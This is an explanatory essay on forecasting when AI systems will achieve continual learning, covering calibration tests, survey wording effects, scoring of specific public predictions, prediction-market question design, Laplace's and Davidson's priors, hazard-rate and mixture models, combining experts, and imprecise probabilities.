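Suppose Ana makes many forecasts at 80%, and someone suspects that only 70% of those events happen. If she is well calibrated, her share of hits over *n* independent questions will vary around 80% with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*) = 0.4 ÷ √*n*

A common standard of evidence is a gap of two standard errors. The gap here is 0.1, so 2 × 0.4 ÷ √*n* must equal 0.1, which gives √*n* = 8 and *n* = 64.

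Even 64 questions would reveal Ana's overconfidence only about half the time, because with a true rate of 70%, she has an even chance of scoring slightly above 70% in the sample. Revealing it four times out of five takes about 140 questions. If the gap between her stated and true rates were five percentage points instead of ten, each test would need four times as many questions.

Judging calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and nobody has nearly enough of them on lasting memory. Of the six dates that well-known people in AI have publicly predicted, only Douglas's has passed. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which covered four subjects, had only 38 resolved questions when the organizers reviewed it.

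The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. The researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Cotra judged a milestone much like the theorem one "done in spirit" by August 2026, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem the next month. Both forecasts were far too late because of the same surprise, that AI became very good at mathematics, so counting them as two separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against the researchers.

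Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap costs. If every pair of *n* questions has a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 64 questions are worth fewer than five, and no number of extra questions would raise the total above five. Questions about AI memory probably have a higher correlation than that. A reliable way to update weights during use would improve scores on memory benchmarks, settle bets about weight updates and make AI employees more useful, all within a few months.

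Adding questions from other subjects would reduce the overlap, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, warns that good calibration in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. There is also no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The RAND report bases its doubts partly on Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but that finding came from the misread spreadsheet.

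In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts about AI progress, but in spring 2026 they predicted an earlier date for one milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. It may take until the 2030s to find out how accurate each group was.

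### Why are dates harder to score than yes-or-no questions?

A median date is hard to grade because a well-calibrated forecaster's medians should be too early half the time and too late the other half. Continual learning could therefore arrive in 2029 or 2036 without showing that Patel's original median of 2032 was a bad forecast. Scoring him properly would require his probability for each year.

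Confident claims are easier to test. Amodei was at least 95% sure that Patel would have an AI editor as good as a human one within ten years. If that hasn't happened by early 2036, Amodei's Brier score for this forecast will be at least 0.90. A well-calibrated person who says 95% is wrong only one time in 20, so a failure would be much stronger evidence against Amodei's calibration than Douglas's failed forecast is against his. But nobody can confirm a failure for another nine years.

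Until the breakthrough happens, only people who gave early dates can be proved wrong. This is partly why everyone who has been wrong so far was an optimist. If a laboratory solved the problem next spring, Sutskever's whole range, 2030 to 2045, would turn out to be too late.

Forecasters also change their dates before anyone can test them. According to the RAND report, Kokotajlo moved his date for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and a few months later he was moving other dates earlier. The report calls such revisions healthy, and it's right, because forecasters should respond to new evidence. But revisions make it unclear which forecast to grade. If someone forecast 80% for 11 months and 5% for the final month, and the event didn't happen, their Brier score would be 0.0025 on the last forecast but about 0.59 averaged over the year. The average is fairer because people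 had to make decisions all year.

A forecaster's revisions offer a partial test of calibration. If outsiders can predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster should have made it already. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. The RAND report treats the general shift toward earlier dates as meaningful evidence that AI is closer. The shift could equally mean that forecasters were slow to react, in which case their present dates may still be too late. Two revisions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

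Incentives can lead forecasters to state an earlier or later date than they believe. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI were partly marketing. An early date can attract investors and recruits. People who worry about AI's dangers may also give early dates, since a warning that comes too late does more harm than one that comes too soon. A cautious academic has the opposite incentive, because a failed prediction for next year can soon embarrass whoever made it, while few people will check a prediction for 2045. A scoring rule such as the Brier score encourages honesty only if forecasters expect someone to apply it.

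Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore said his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Forecasts that continual learning will arrive soon could draw money and talent to the problem and so come true, or they could alarm companies or governments into slowing down. The AI Futures Project assumed no deliberate slowdown when it gave its November dates, so if those dates prove too early, people could argue over whether Anthropic's delay was large enough to explain the error.

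### How much does the wording matter?

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what the forecaster believed, but a forecaster's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to answer one of two versions of nearly the same question. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while the other estimated this for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

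| Wording in 2023 | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, both ways of asking combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both ways of asking combined | 2116 |
| Every task, asked for the year when the chance reaches a given level | About 2040 |
| Every task, asked for the chance by a given year | About 2057 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates in the first two rows should be close. They are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem more remote. Respondents may also have thought of physical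 work only when the question mentioned occupations, or, despite the instructions, counted the time employers would take to adopt the machines.

The last two rows of the table show a separate effect, that of question format. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the task question, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

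Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues included a third approach in the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the direct answer for tasks and far from the one for occupations. This is a mild reason to trust the task date more, though the calculation assumes that the speed of progress stays constant.

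Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, explaining that the surveys keep every version of a question because answers are so sensitive to wording. But she also sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the task and occupation answers into one headline forecast, with moderate confidence that this would be an improvement. It also proposes, with very high confidence, showing the range of individual answers. A combined date would be easier to report, but it would fall between two answers that are many decades apart, and few respondents may believe it.

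No one has tested the dates for continual learning in this way. Patel and Kokotajlo both named the year they thought the chance would reach 50%, the format that produced earlier dates in the survey. If someone had asked Patel in 2025 for the chance by 2032, he might have said less than 50%. He has thought about the question for much longer than most survey respondents, so the effect may be smaller for him.

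### Was Sholto Douglas right about 2026?

Douglas predicted that continual learning would "probably" be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. To score that prediction, someone has to turn "probably" into a number. If it means 70%, the Brier score penalty for a failure is 0.49. Transformer's version left out "probably", so a reader might take him to be 95% sure, which would raise the penalty for the same failure to 0.90.

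Criterion (a) requires a model's weights to update during use without catastrophic forgetting. As of early December 2026, no company has announced a leading general model that does this for ordinary users. Cursor's Tab feature has only one narrow skill, and Google's sleep method has worked only in models with up to 8 billion weights.

In the newest result, from late November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model with 27 billion weights that can adjust its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought that people might one day cite the paper as a major turning point. In the test he describes, the model had to repair an error in a broken version of itself, and larger models did better. This self-repair is impressive, but it isn't the same as learning a client's preferences over several months without losing the ability to do the accounts.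 Douglas was wrong on (a), although research moved in his direction.

He has the best chance of being right under criterion (b), improvement over months by any means. Agents with notes or long contexts do learn from experience over a run of related problems, and they got better at it during 2026. According to Snorkel AI, Anthropic reported when it released Fable that the model beat systems built on Opus or Sonnet in Continual Learning Bench. Anthropic had trained Fable to extract general rules from experience and manage its own memory. *When Memories Get Good* forecast that this ordinary kind of continual learning would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and that looks reasonable so far.

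But a run of tens of problems isn't months of work, and nobody has published a trial that lasts that long. On the loosest reading of (b), any improvement from notes is enough, but assistants were already keeping useful notes when Douglas spoke, so he would have been predicting something that had already happened.

Criterion (c), learning any white-collar job as well as a person does, is the easiest to judge, because one job that AI can't learn is enough to fail it. In August, Patel still thought that notes alone wouldn't let AI do whole jobs as well as people (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*). In November, GPT-6 couldn't do the job of his video editor, so the criterion had not been met.

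The table gives Douglas's score at 70% and, for comparison, the score of an imaginary skeptic who said 20%.

| Test | Met by early December 2026? | Douglas, at 70% | Skeptic, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Weights update in use | No | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| (b) Loosely: gains over a run of problems | Yes | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| (b) Strictly: gains over months of work | Not shown | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| (c) Any job, as well as a person | No | 0.49 | 0.04 |

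Douglas's prediction succeeds in one row and fails in three, though the facts are the same in every row. The number of rows doesn't matter, since anyone could add more; the verdict depends on what he meant. He was talking about a problem that people such as Patel considered a major obstacle to general AI, and Patel plainly isn't satisfied. The fairest verdict is that the prediction failed, but well-calibrated 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten, so this failure is only a small reason to doubt his other forecasts.

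### What would a good public question say?

The closest thing to an official verdict on 2026 will be the resolution of Manifold's question on "a significant advance in continual learning", due around January 1, 2027. The question's creator will decide any unclear case. The rules require a model to have humanlike long-term memory and to avoid the egregious memory errors that bots regularly make in the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. A model could easily avoid those errors and still remember much less than a person, so traders may be betting on different standards.

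Other questions on the site are more precise but attract few traders. The one about weight-based learning in a top-ten model before 2028 stood at 57% in May 2026, with 12 traders. Its rules don't require the version that learns to be the one that earned the ranking, so a company might satisfy them with a weaker version of its best model. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* stood at 25% in March, with only three traders. Its title sets a deadline a year earlier, but its rules still say "before January 1, 2028", apparently because the creator copied them. If a qualifying model came out in mid-2027, the answer would be no according to the title but yes according to the rules. The question on a "major breakthrough" before 2027 was at 40% in October 2025, and better use of long contexts could satisfy it. Metaculus seems to have no question specifically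 on lasting memory.

A better question for (b) might be "By December 31, 2028, will a published trial in at least 20 workplaces show that an AI system on general sale makes at most half as many errors in its sixth month as a fresh copy of the same system given the same work?" The comparison with a fresh copy matters most because it separates what the system has learned on the job from what it could already do, as in Continual Learning Bench. It also prevents a company from passing by upgrading the underlying model halfway through, as long as both copies get the upgrade. The judges shouldn't know which copy did which work.

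The choice of tasks for a trial matters as well. Parth Asawa, who led the work on Continual Learning Bench, pointed out in a talk at AI Engineer (2026) that remembering a fact doesn't necessarily show learning that improves later performance. He also said that models have trained on so much material that it's hard to find a task that is new to them. A trial should therefore use material that can't have been in the model's training data, such as one company's private filing system or one client's taste in captions, and it should count errors in later work instead of asking the model to repeat what it was told.

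Small changes would adapt the question to the other criteria. For (a), the experimenters would delete all stored text before the final test and check that scores on unrelated abilities hadn't fallen. For (c), they would replace the fresh copy with a human trainee and cover a wide range of occupations. A site that ran all three questions could see whether forecasters disagree about AI or only about definitions. It could also ask half the forecasters for a date and half for a probability, as Grace and colleagues did.

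The hardest clause to write covers what happens if nobody runs the trial. If the question then resolves to no, forecasters who correctly expected the ability will be scored as wrong because nobody paid for a test. If the site cancels the question, nobody gets a score. The simplest solution is to fund the trial before opening the question.

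## How can one state a date for a single breakthrough under deep uncertainty?

If a forecaster shows how she got from her assumptions to a date, readers can check her reasoning even though her calibration on lasting memory can't be tested yet. The simplest methods need only one or two assumptions, and changing one can move the date by decades.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any observations, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *N* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

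The rule also works for a run of failures. If researchers have spent *T* years on a problem without solving it, the chance of one more year without success is (*T* + 1) ÷ (*T* + 2). For the year after that it is (*T* + 2) ÷ (*T* + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of success within the next *n* years is

*n* ÷ (*T* + *n* + 1)

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so by the end of 2026 they have gone 37 years without a full solution. The chance of one within the next ten years is 10 ÷ 48, or 21%. But a forecaster could start counting in 2020, when GPT-3 appeared and people began to want language models that learn on the job. That leaves only 6 years without a solution, and the chance rises to 10 ÷ 17, or 59%.

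The two start dates imply different reference classes, meaning sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. A forecaster who counts from 1989 treats lasting learning as an old, stubborn problem with neural networks, while one who counts from 2020 treats it as one of many faults in language models, several of which developers have fixed within a few years. The resolution criteria can help a forecaster choose between the dates. Criterion (a), weights that update during use without forgetting, is close to the problem that researchers described in 1989. Criterion (b), improvement over months by any means, allows notes and long contexts, which hardly anyone could have tried before 2020.

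Davidson (2021) found the same sensitivity when he applied the rule to general AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Moving the start of the count from 1800 to 2000 raised the chance of success by 2036 from 7% to 43%. Worse, he found that before any work has begun, the rule gives an ambitious research project a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is absurdly high. The results also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

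### Davidson's refinement

Davidson keeps Laplace's arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and she otherwise learns from failure as Laplace's rule does, the chance of success within *n* more years becomes

*n* ÷ (*T* + *n* + *N* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. A forecaster who starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 20 gives even odds of success within the first 19 years. Davidson also gives an example, with made-up data, in which researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 61. The table shows the chance of solving continual learning within ten years of the end of 2026.

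| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1989 | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 21% | 59% |
| 1 in 20 | 15% | 29% |
| 1 in 61 | 9% | 13% |

The start date matters less when the forecaster already expected a hard problem, because a few years of failure barely change her estimate. The first-year chance matters more, and it comes from judgment. Davidson recommends looking at several reference classes and weighing them by how relevant they seem. For general AI, one of the classes he considered was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and called all his arguments for that range fairly weak.

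Counting calendar years also ignores how much work people do in each one. When Davidson counted researchers' working years instead, his central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he counted growth in computing power it rose to 15%. The difference could be larger for continual learning, which has recently attracted far more interest. With a first-year chance of 1 in 20, counting the next five calendar years gives a chance of 5 ÷ 61, or 8%. If researchers do as much work in those five years as in the previous 37, counting the work gives 37 ÷ 93, or 40%.

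Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He left out all evidence about how close researchers were, which he acknowledged some people consider the most important evidence. Anyone who has followed AI since 2021 would want to add it. His method works best as a check on a forecaster's starting point. For instance, someone who gives lasting learning a 2% chance within ten years must have expected the problem to take centuries from the start, since 37 years of failure alone can't justify so low a number.

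### Yearly odds that rise or fall

Forecasters can also estimate the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. With a constant yearly hazard rate *h*, the chance of success within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, which was about seven years away. If the chance were the same each year, it would be 9.4% a year. But he expected it to fall after 2030, as growth in computing power slows. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he described his distribution as lognormal, a lopsided curve with an early peak and a long tail. He summarized it as "this decade or bust", explaining that "bust" meant lower odds in each later year.

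Two patterns can have the same median and still differ in almost every other way. The second row below is an invented example that follows Patel's reasoning, starting in mid-2025.

| Yearly chance | By mid-2030 | By mid-2032 | By mid-2040 | By mid-2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% throughout | 39% | 50% | 77% | 86% |
| 12% until mid-2030, then 3% | 47% | 50% | 61% | 67% |

Both forecasters would say "2032" if asked for a single date, but one assigns twice the probability that the other does to AI still lacking the ability in 2045.

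Patel's argument was about general AI and is less convincing for lasting memory alone. Slower growth in computing power would hurt a method that needs ever larger training runs more than one that needs a clever idea, although testing ideas also takes computing power. AI that speeds up research could also raise the yearly odds of a breakthrough before any slowdown in computing growth lowers them.

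### A mixture of hypotheses

A forecaster's yearly odds of a breakthrough can fall even if research does not slow down, because each year of failure is evidence that the problem is hard. To make this explicit with a mixture model, the forecaster lists several hypotheses about what the problem requires, gives each a weight, and works out a distribution of dates for each.

The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that engineering is enough, meaning better notes, retrieval and software around today's models, with a median wait of one year. She gives a 50% chance that researchers need one new method, perhaps a successor to Google's sleep framework, with a median wait of four years. She gives the remaining 25% to the need for a new paradigm, as Sutskever and Sutton believe, with a median wait of 15 years. Under each hypothesis the hazard rate is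 constant, so if the median wait is *m*, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is

0.5^(*t* ÷ *m*)

For the new method after two years, that is 0.5^(2 ÷ 4), or 71%. She then multiplies each result by its hypothesis's weight and adds the products.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Unsolved after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering is enough | 25% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
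| One new method | 50% | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| New paradigm | 25% | 91% | 79% | 63% |
| Weighted total, unsolved | | 64% | 42% | 25% |
| Chance of success | | 36% | 58% | 75% |

Now suppose two years pass without success. To get the new weights, she divides each hypothesis's share of the unsolved cases by the total, which before rounding is 64.4%:

- engineering: 0.25 × 25% ÷ 64.4% ≈ 10%
- one new method: 0.50 × 70.7% ÷ 64.4% ≈ 55%
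- new paradigm: 0.25 × 91.2% ÷ 64.4% ≈ 35%

Her median was 3.6 years away at the start. After two years of failure it is 5.3 years away, so the median date has moved back by almost four years. She has followed the rules of probability exactly, although people often mock forecasters whose dates keep receding. Over the same two years, her estimate of the chance of success in the coming year falls from 22% to 15%, even though the hazard rate under each hypothesis stays the same.

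Companies have been improving notes and retrieval for years, so by the same calculation, a forecaster who gave engineering a 25% weight and a one-year median in December 2024 should have lowered that weight to about 10% by now. She can keep it at 25% only if she has positive evidence, such as the gains that agents with memory made on benchmarks in 2026.

This mixture also assumes that the breakthrough will eventually happen, because an event with a constant hazard rate always does. Allowing for failure changes the middle of such a forecast much less than its tail. Moving five percentage points of probability from the new paradigm to "never" lowers the five-year chance only from 58% to 57%, but it moves the date by which she is 90% sure of success from 2049 to 2058.

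The weights matter more. If she gave engineering 10% and the new paradigm 35%, with 5% still on "never", the five-year chance would be 46%. If she gave engineering 40% and the new paradigm 5%, it would be 69%. Much of the disagreement between people such as Lambert and Sutskever would show up in those weights, and they could then argue about the weights directly.

### Forecasts that depend on early signs

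Patel expects plenty of warning before continual learning is completely solved. Laboratories have a reason to release anything useful quickly, so he thinks a "broken early version" will come first. If he is right, a forecaster should lower her odds of a full solution in the next few months whenever no such version exists. Laplace's rule and Davidson's refinement can't take its absence into account, and Davidson lists overly high near-term probabilities as a weakness of his method.

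A named early sign turns this idea into numbers. The State of AI Report's prediction for 2027, that an agent will halve its failure rate in a month without a new underlying model, would make a good one. Suppose our forecaster thinks this has a 70% chance of happening in 2027 if engineering is enough, 20% if researchers need one new method, and 10% otherwise. Using her weights, the overall chance is

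0.25 × 70% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 30%

If the sign appears, the weight on engineering rises from 25% to 17.5 ÷ 30, or 58%, and the chance of lasting learning by the end of 2031 rises from 57% to 77%. If it doesn't appear, that chance falls to 49%. The calculation assumes that the sign helps her tell the hypotheses apart but gives no information about timing within each one.

The two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, have to average out to the original one, and they do, since 0.3 × 77% + 0.7 × 49% is about 57%. A pundit is therefore inconsistent if they say that good news from a laboratory would greatly increase their confidence but that a year without news would make no difference.

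Conditional forecasts also help people find out what they disagree about. Kokotajlo's 2025 date depended on superhuman programming coming first and then speeding up the research on learning. A critic can dispute either step and accept the other, and each choice produces a different forecast.

### Combining experts who disagree

Readers who can't judge the arguments themselves may want to combine several experts' estimates. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the simple average is 5.5%. A popular alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, 1:99 and 1:9, multiply them and take the square root. This gives odds of about 1:30, or 3.2%.

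*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average when a reader trusts both experts but doesn't know which one to believe. As with a mixture, if each expert starts from a different assumption and only one assumption can be true, the reader should weight their forecasts by how likely each assumption is. The simple average also can't be ruined by one extreme answer, whereas combining the odds gives 0% if one expert says 0%, however many others say 50%.

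Combining odds handles new evidence better than taking a simple average. Suppose both experts agree that a laboratory's result multiplies the odds of the event by ten. If the reader combines the odds, she gets 25% whether she adds the new evidence before or after combining. If she takes the simple average, she gets 31% when the experts update first and 37% when she averages first, though the order shouldn't matter.

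The simple average can also make two events look connected when both experts consider them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which one expert gives each event a chance of one third and the other gives each two thirds. Each event's average chance is 50%, so if the events were independent, both would happen 25% of the time. But the experts' chances of both happening average about 28%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because seeing one event happen is a reason to put more trust in the expert who gave the higher chances.

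For continual learning, the simple average seems the better choice because forecasters disagree about what the problem requires. Lambert thinks better use of context will mostly solve it, while Sutskever thinks a basic principle is missing, and they can't both be right. Combining odds would suit forecasters who agree on what the problem requires but have each seen different evidence.

Averaging dates is riskier. One expert might be 80% sure of a date between 2027 and 2029, with a median of 2028, while another is 80% sure of one between 2037 and 2043, with a median of 2040. Averaging their dates gives a median of 2034 and an 80% range from 2032 to 2036. Averaging their probabilities instead gives the whole period between 2029 and 2037 at most a 10% chance. Averaging the dates therefore puts 80% confidence in years that both experts consider unlikely.

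*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* proves that averaging quantiles (the dates that go with a given probability) always gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but with less spread. That can be an advantage when averaging probabilities would produce too wide a range. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found in data from 49 studies that quantile averages were the most precise but less accurate statistically. In 28 of the studies, a standard test would reject the claim that they were accurate. Experts disagree so widely about lasting memory that the narrow range from averaging their quantiles would mostly be false precision.

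### Is one number right at all?

Each method so far gives a single probability for each date. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. In the same year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes denied that people could use practical judgment to put a number on every probability. Some philosophers and statisticians have since argued that a forecaster with poor evidence should give a range, such as 20% to 60%, and not pick a number within it.

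Giving a range of probabilities is different from giving a range of dates. A forecaster who is 80% sure that an event will happen between 2028 and 2045 can still have an exact probability for every year. Someone who gives a range of probabilities claims that the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, even for a single year.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of such evidence. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote that "there are limits to the power of reason", thought the same about any claim with little evidence behind it.

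A range can also distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses would give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might give the same number based on much less evidence. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, one more head moves the well-tested coin from 50% to 50.5% and the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the coin they know.

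Many people have preferences that no single set of probabilities can fit. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, as if red were more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if blue were more likely than red. A range of probabilities for blue, from zero to two thirds, can fit both choices. But people may instead choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers a bet on unknown odds has an unfair advantage.

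The argument for exact numbers begins with decisions. On a view that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses two bets to argue that ranges lead to bad choices. Applied to lasting learning by the end of 2031, they would be:

- Bet A loses $10 if it arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't.
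- Bet B wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A forecaster with an exact probability will always take at least one, because bet A is worth taking if her probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose her probability is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Most rules for making decisions with ranges let her refuse both bets, one after the other, and give up a certain $5.

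She could avoid this by betting as though her probability were the midpoint, 45%. But then, Elga argues, she has an exact number after all, and the range has no effect on her bets. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different numbers, as long as each number is exact.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that his argument does not defeat one rule used by defenders of ranges, which is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. A forecaster who follows this rule and thinks ahead will see that if she takes bet A, she will also take bet B and be certain to gain $5, whereas if she refuses bet A, she will gain nothing. However, the rule can require people to pay to avoid learning relevant information. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's standards of rationality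 are too strict and that people with ranges can make sensible series of decisions.

Ranges also make learning difficult. Someone who starts with the full range, from 0% to 100%, will still have it after any amount of ordinary evidence, because such evidence can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Walley accepted this and said that complete ignorance was a trivial state that people shouldn't expect to be useful. Evidence can change a narrower range. If it multiplies the odds by four, for example, a range of 10% to 80% becomes 31% to 94%.

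The best objection to an exact number is that it can hide the assumptions behind it. Laplace's rule gives 21% or 59% depending on a start date that nobody can settle, and a forecaster who publishes 40% has concealed that choice. The best objection to a range is that it may not tell someone who has to act how to choose. A practical compromise is to publish an exact distribution for each set of assumptions and show how far the answer moves when the assumptions change. Readers who need a single number can then use the assumptions they find most convincing, and those who prefer a range can see where it comes from.

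### Plans that work for many dates

A third group would rather work on the decision than on the forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the results. They worry that a plan tuned to the best guess may fail when something surprising happens. They recommend using a computer to test plans against hundreds to millions of possible futures and looking for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Such plans usually change as new information comes in.

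In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) used sustainable development over the 21st century as their test case and found that no fixed strategy performed well across the range of futures. A more successful plan set a target for cutting pollution but relaxed it if the cost rose too high. They call this kind of built-in adjustment a safety valve.

The small video company from the first section faces a simpler version of the problem. It could wait for an AI editor that learns on the job, train people on long contracts, or train one editor and review the decision every year. The table gives invented profits, in thousands of dollars, for three possible arrival dates.

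| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AI | 100 | 20 | −60 | 160 |
| Long contracts | 40 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| One editor, yearly review | 80 | 70 | 90 | 20 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible in the same future. The yearly review is never the best plan, but its regret is never more than $20,000, while the regret from waiting could reach $160,000.

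A supporter of exact probabilities would object that the planner has used probabilities without stating them, since including 2045 and leaving out 2100 amounts to a judgment about what is likely. Comparing plans by their largest regret also means that one far-fetched future can determine the choice if the loss in it is big enough. Planners answer that people who will never agree on probabilities can often agree on a plan.

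Both sides can be satisfied in this example, because the yearly review has the highest expected profit whenever the chance of arrival in 2028 is between 20% and 71%, however the rest is divided between the other two dates. The owner doesn't need to know whether the chance is 35% or 50%. If a forecaster showed it was below 20%, the long contracts would be better, so extra research is worth paying for only if it might move the estimate across one of those limits.

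### A model forecast

A useful public forecast would give enough detail for a supporter of any of these views to use it. The example below applies the mixture, with 5% on "never", to the workplace test for criterion (b). Its numbers follow from the invented weights, so they illustrate the form of a good forecast and aren't an estimate of the real date.

The event is the release of an AI system on general sale that makes at most half as many errors in its sixth month in a workplace as a fresh copy of the same system given the same work. Notes and any other kind of memory are allowed. A trial in at least 20 workplaces, funded in advance, will determine whether a system qualifies, and the date that counts is the day it went on sale. The chance is 10% by mid-2027, 25% by early 2028, 50% by late 2030 and 75% by late 2037. The chance that it happens after 2050 or never is 12%, including 5% for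 never. The chance by the end of 2031 is 57% with a 25% weight on engineering, 46% with a 10% weight and 69% with a 40% weight, where the weight on needing a new paradigm changes by the opposite amount. If an agent halves its failure rate in a month of work during 2027, without a new underlying model, the chance by the end of 2031 will rise to 77%. If none does, it will fall to 49%. If no system on sale by the end of 2028 passes the test, the median will move to 2034.
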